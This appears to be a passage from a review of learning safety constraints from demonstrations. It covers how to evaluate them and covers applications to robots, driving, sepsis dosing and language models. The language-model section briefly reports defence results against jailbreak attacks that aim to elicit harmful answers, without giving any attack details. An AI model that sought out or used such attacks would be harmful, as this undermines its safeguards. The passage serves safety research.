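The tests should also use the same reward information that will be available in practice. When Zhang and colleagues inferred the half-cheetah's constraint using a neural network's estimate of the task reward, violations rose from 54 to 134 steps per 1,000. They fell to 51 when the network also learned how the reward changes with small changes in state and action. But this training required the true reward function, which designers may not have.

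Designers should count violations of each limit separately, since an agent may keep within one and break another. One agent in the locomotion tests had a violation rate of 0.1 percent for speed and 43 percent for tilt. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) reports each type of violation alongside the reward, the number of steps and the distance travelled. The distance helps identify an agent that is safe only because it barely moves.

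**Safe behaviour.** Counting violations won't reveal an over-cautious constraint, so designers also need recordings of safe behaviour that the constraint should allow. These should include experts with other goals and harmless but unusual ways of doing the task. Designers should measure false alarms per run as well as per step. If errors are independent, a network that wrongly forbids 1 safe step in 1,000 will forbid at least one step in 63 percent of safe runs that last 1,000 steps.

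Zhang and colleagues' results for the ant show why this test is necessary. The true limit was at −3. Their solver placed it at −2.05, while an older method placed it at −3.99. An agent that obeys the first constraint stays within the true limit but can't use some safe positions, while one that obeys the second can go almost a full unit too far. Counting violations would therefore reveal only the second error, even though the two are about the same size.

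**Changed dynamics.** Designers should then keep the constraint fixed and change the robot or its surroundings, for example by weakening the brakes or making the floor slippery. They should test the old policy under the new conditions, then retrain it and test it again. If only the retrained policy is safe, the constraint still works, but the policy will need retraining for every new robot.

In the benchmark's easier version of this test, the methods learn the constraint in an environment that already has random noise. They generally performed well until the noise became large. Moderate noise reduced violations for the classifier and the maximum-entropy method because it made their constraints stricter, which is another reason to test whether a constraint allows safe behaviour.

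Inspecting the learned constraint can reveal errors in situations that the test runs never reached. If the constraint depends on only two quantities, designers can draw it as a map. Otherwise, they can plot the learned cost against one quantity at a time, such as speed or distance, and check whether the cost rises in the right direction and at a sensible point.

A score for the overlap between the learned and true unsafe regions is also useful, but it depends on the cut-off for counting a position as unsafe. For their mazes, Zhang and colleagues count the riskiest 15 percent of positions as unsafe, which makes it possible to compare methods whose costs are on different scales. With this cut-off, however, a constraint that forbade the whole maze could score as well as a correct one if it gave the most dangerous positions the highest costs. Designers should therefore also calculate the overlap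 using the cut-off that the agent will use.

### A robot car on a model road

Liu and colleagues write that most tests of learned constraints take place in simulation, and that few studies have examined how well the constraints carry over to real-world control. One real trial used Hugessen and colleagues' method in Duckietown, a platform for small robot cars that drive on model roads. According to *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, the known reward was for speed, and the constraint to learn was staying in the right-hand lane. The expert was a scripted controller that steered towards a point further along the lane, using exact positions available only in the simulator.

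The researchers compared the method with training on speed alone, training on a hand-designed reward, and ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with no known reward. They trained each version in simulation for 4 million steps with three random seeds, then tested it over 50 runs. On the larger of two loops, the car with the learned constraint spent nearly twice as much time in the correct lane as the car trained on speed alone.

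The car with the learned constraint still spent more time out of the lane than the car with the hand-designed reward. But the car with the hand-designed reward made hardly any progress, and neither did the one trained by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Distance driven in the correct lane would be a better measure. For example, a car that drives 20 metres and stays in the lane for 60 percent of them covers 12 metres correctly, while one that creeps forward 2 metres without leaving the lane covers only 2. The hand-designed reward may also have put too much weight on lane-keeping, so a better one might have done as well as the learned constraint.

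The large loop was one of the training maps, so this result doesn't show that the car could handle a new road. For the real trial, the researchers chose the best of the three policies trained on the small loop and ran it on a physical copy of that loop. The car made a few successful turns around it, although they hadn't prepared the policy for differences between the simulator and the real world. This is encouraging, but they report no lane times or failure counts for the real car and didn't run the other versions on the real road.

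In 2025, Qiu and colleagues tested a learned constraint on a real seven-joint arm. Like the Duckietown trial, this was a small demonstration that such a constraint can work on a real machine. Neither trial measured how often it would fail in regular use.

### Recordings of real drivers

*DRIVE* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses drone recordings of real drivers at urban intersections as its demonstrations. The method learns to give a low cost to changes in position and speed that are typical of human drivers, and a higher cost to unusual ones. A planner then looks for a fast route that keeps this cost at or below 0.05 throughout and obeys hand-written limits on speed, acceleration and the distance to the car in front.

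Geng and colleagues then tested the system on recordings of roundabouts and motorways without retraining it. They report that it broke the learned limit 0.00 percent of the time. But the planner's purpose was to keep within that limit, so the result is no evidence that the limit itself was right. The hand-written rule of staying at least 10 metres behind the car in front is a more independent check. Violations of this rule were more common on unfamiliar roads:

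| Recordings | Learned limit broken | 10-metre gap broken |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections, set used for training | 0.00% | 1.18% |
| Intersections, second set | 0.08% | 3.31% |
| Roundabouts | 0.00% | 4.70% |
| Motorways | 0.00% | 4.58% |

Another problem is that the formula for learning the cost treats the normalising term, which corresponds to Z in the maximum-entropy model, as a constant. Taken literally, this means the data fit best when every change has a cost of zero, so the limit would forbid nothing. The actual training may have avoided this, but we can't tell from a violation rate of zero. The system has also not driven a real car, and Geng and colleagues leave real-time use in cities to future work.

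### Hospital records

An agent can't learn by trial and error on patients, so medical work must rely on past records. In *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, Fang, Liu and Gong (2024) inferred constraints from records of sepsis treatment and mechanical ventilation. For sepsis, they looked at vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. High doses and sudden changes in dose can be dangerous.

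An earlier reinforcement learning agent recommended doses above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in 7.4 percent of cases, while doctors gave such doses in 2.3 percent. It changed the dose by more than 0.75 from one time point to the next in 21 percent of cases, compared with 2.5 percent for doctors. Fang and colleagues' constraint takes the patient's history into account, because doctors may treat two patients in the same current condition differently. They used a learned model of patients to generate examples of bad treatment without harming anyone. Agents trained under the constraint no longer recommended doses that were too high or changed too suddenly.

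However, some high doses may be appropriate. Doctors sometimes gave them, and Fang and colleagues themselves argue that a simple threshold ignores differences in what patients can tolerate. If some of the patients who received high doses needed them, the constraint is over-cautious.

They also estimated how close the agent came to the best possible treatment. They took equal numbers of patients who survived and patients who died, and ranked them by how far the agent's recommended dose was from the doctor's. The score is the share of survivors in the half where the doses were closest. The constrained agent scored 8.85 percent higher than the earlier one.

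This score can be misleading because doctors tend to give higher doses to sicker patients. Suppose 80 of 100 patients who survived and 30 of 100 who died received a low dose. An agent that recommends the low dose for everyone would agree most closely with the doctors on those 110 patients, about 73 percent of whom survived. It would score well above the 50 percent expected by chance, even though it ignores every patient's condition. Records can show where an agent departs from medical practice, but not what would have happened if doctors had followed its advice.

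### Language models

Researchers have mostly learned safety limits for language models from human labels. In 2024, Dai and colleagues published Safe RLHF (safe reinforcement learning from human feedback). According to Liu and colleagues, this method learns a cost function from people's preferences between answers, then uses a Lagrange multiplier to train the model within a limit on that cost. Liu and colleagues suggest inferring the limits directly from observed data instead of preferences, but list this as an open direction.

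One difficulty is that constraint inference normally relies on a known task reward. A robot's designers can calculate what an expert gave up by avoiding a shortcut, but it is much harder to say how much more helpful a writer's answer would have been without some unstated limit. There are also far more harmless sentences than any dataset can include, so the absence of most of them is no evidence that they are forbidden, as with the terrace that the courier never visited.

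Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, started from Lindner and colleagues' idea of treating mixtures of safe behaviour as safe. They represented a text by the language model's internal activations, a list of up to 4,096 numbers in the models they tested. Activations are in the safe region if features of these numbers satisfy every one of a set of linear limits. Computing the exact region from N safe examples takes time that grows as N^(d/2), where d is the length of the list, so Chen and colleagues instead trained a classifier on examples labelled safe or unsafe. Their method therefore doesn't learn from safe demonstrations alone. If the activations leave the safe region while the model is writing, the method adjusts them to bring them back.

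They tested this on three small models with nine kinds of attack designed to produce harmful answers. The attacks' average success rate fell from 12.9 to 0.3 percent for one model, from 55.8 to 3.3 percent for another and from 27.6 to 11.8 percent for the third. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

They also found that, for all three models, an ordinary neural network was better at telling safe examples from unsafe ones but gave less protection when used to adjust the activations. A constraint's accuracy on labelled examples is therefore a poor guide to how safely a model will behave under it. One of the models also often produced incoherent text under attack. Counting harmful answers would treat this text as a success because it is harmless, just as counting violations would treat a robot that never moves as a success.

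*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) proposes a method closer to inverse constrained reinforcement learning. It learns a reward and a set of constraints together from demonstrations of good and bad behaviour. Training makes the good demonstrations more likely under the reward, and the bad ones less likely under the reward and costs combined. In a text-based game, for example, a bad demonstration might end with the player drinking poison. The method needs bad demonstrations, so someone still has to recognise the dangers and provide examples of them.
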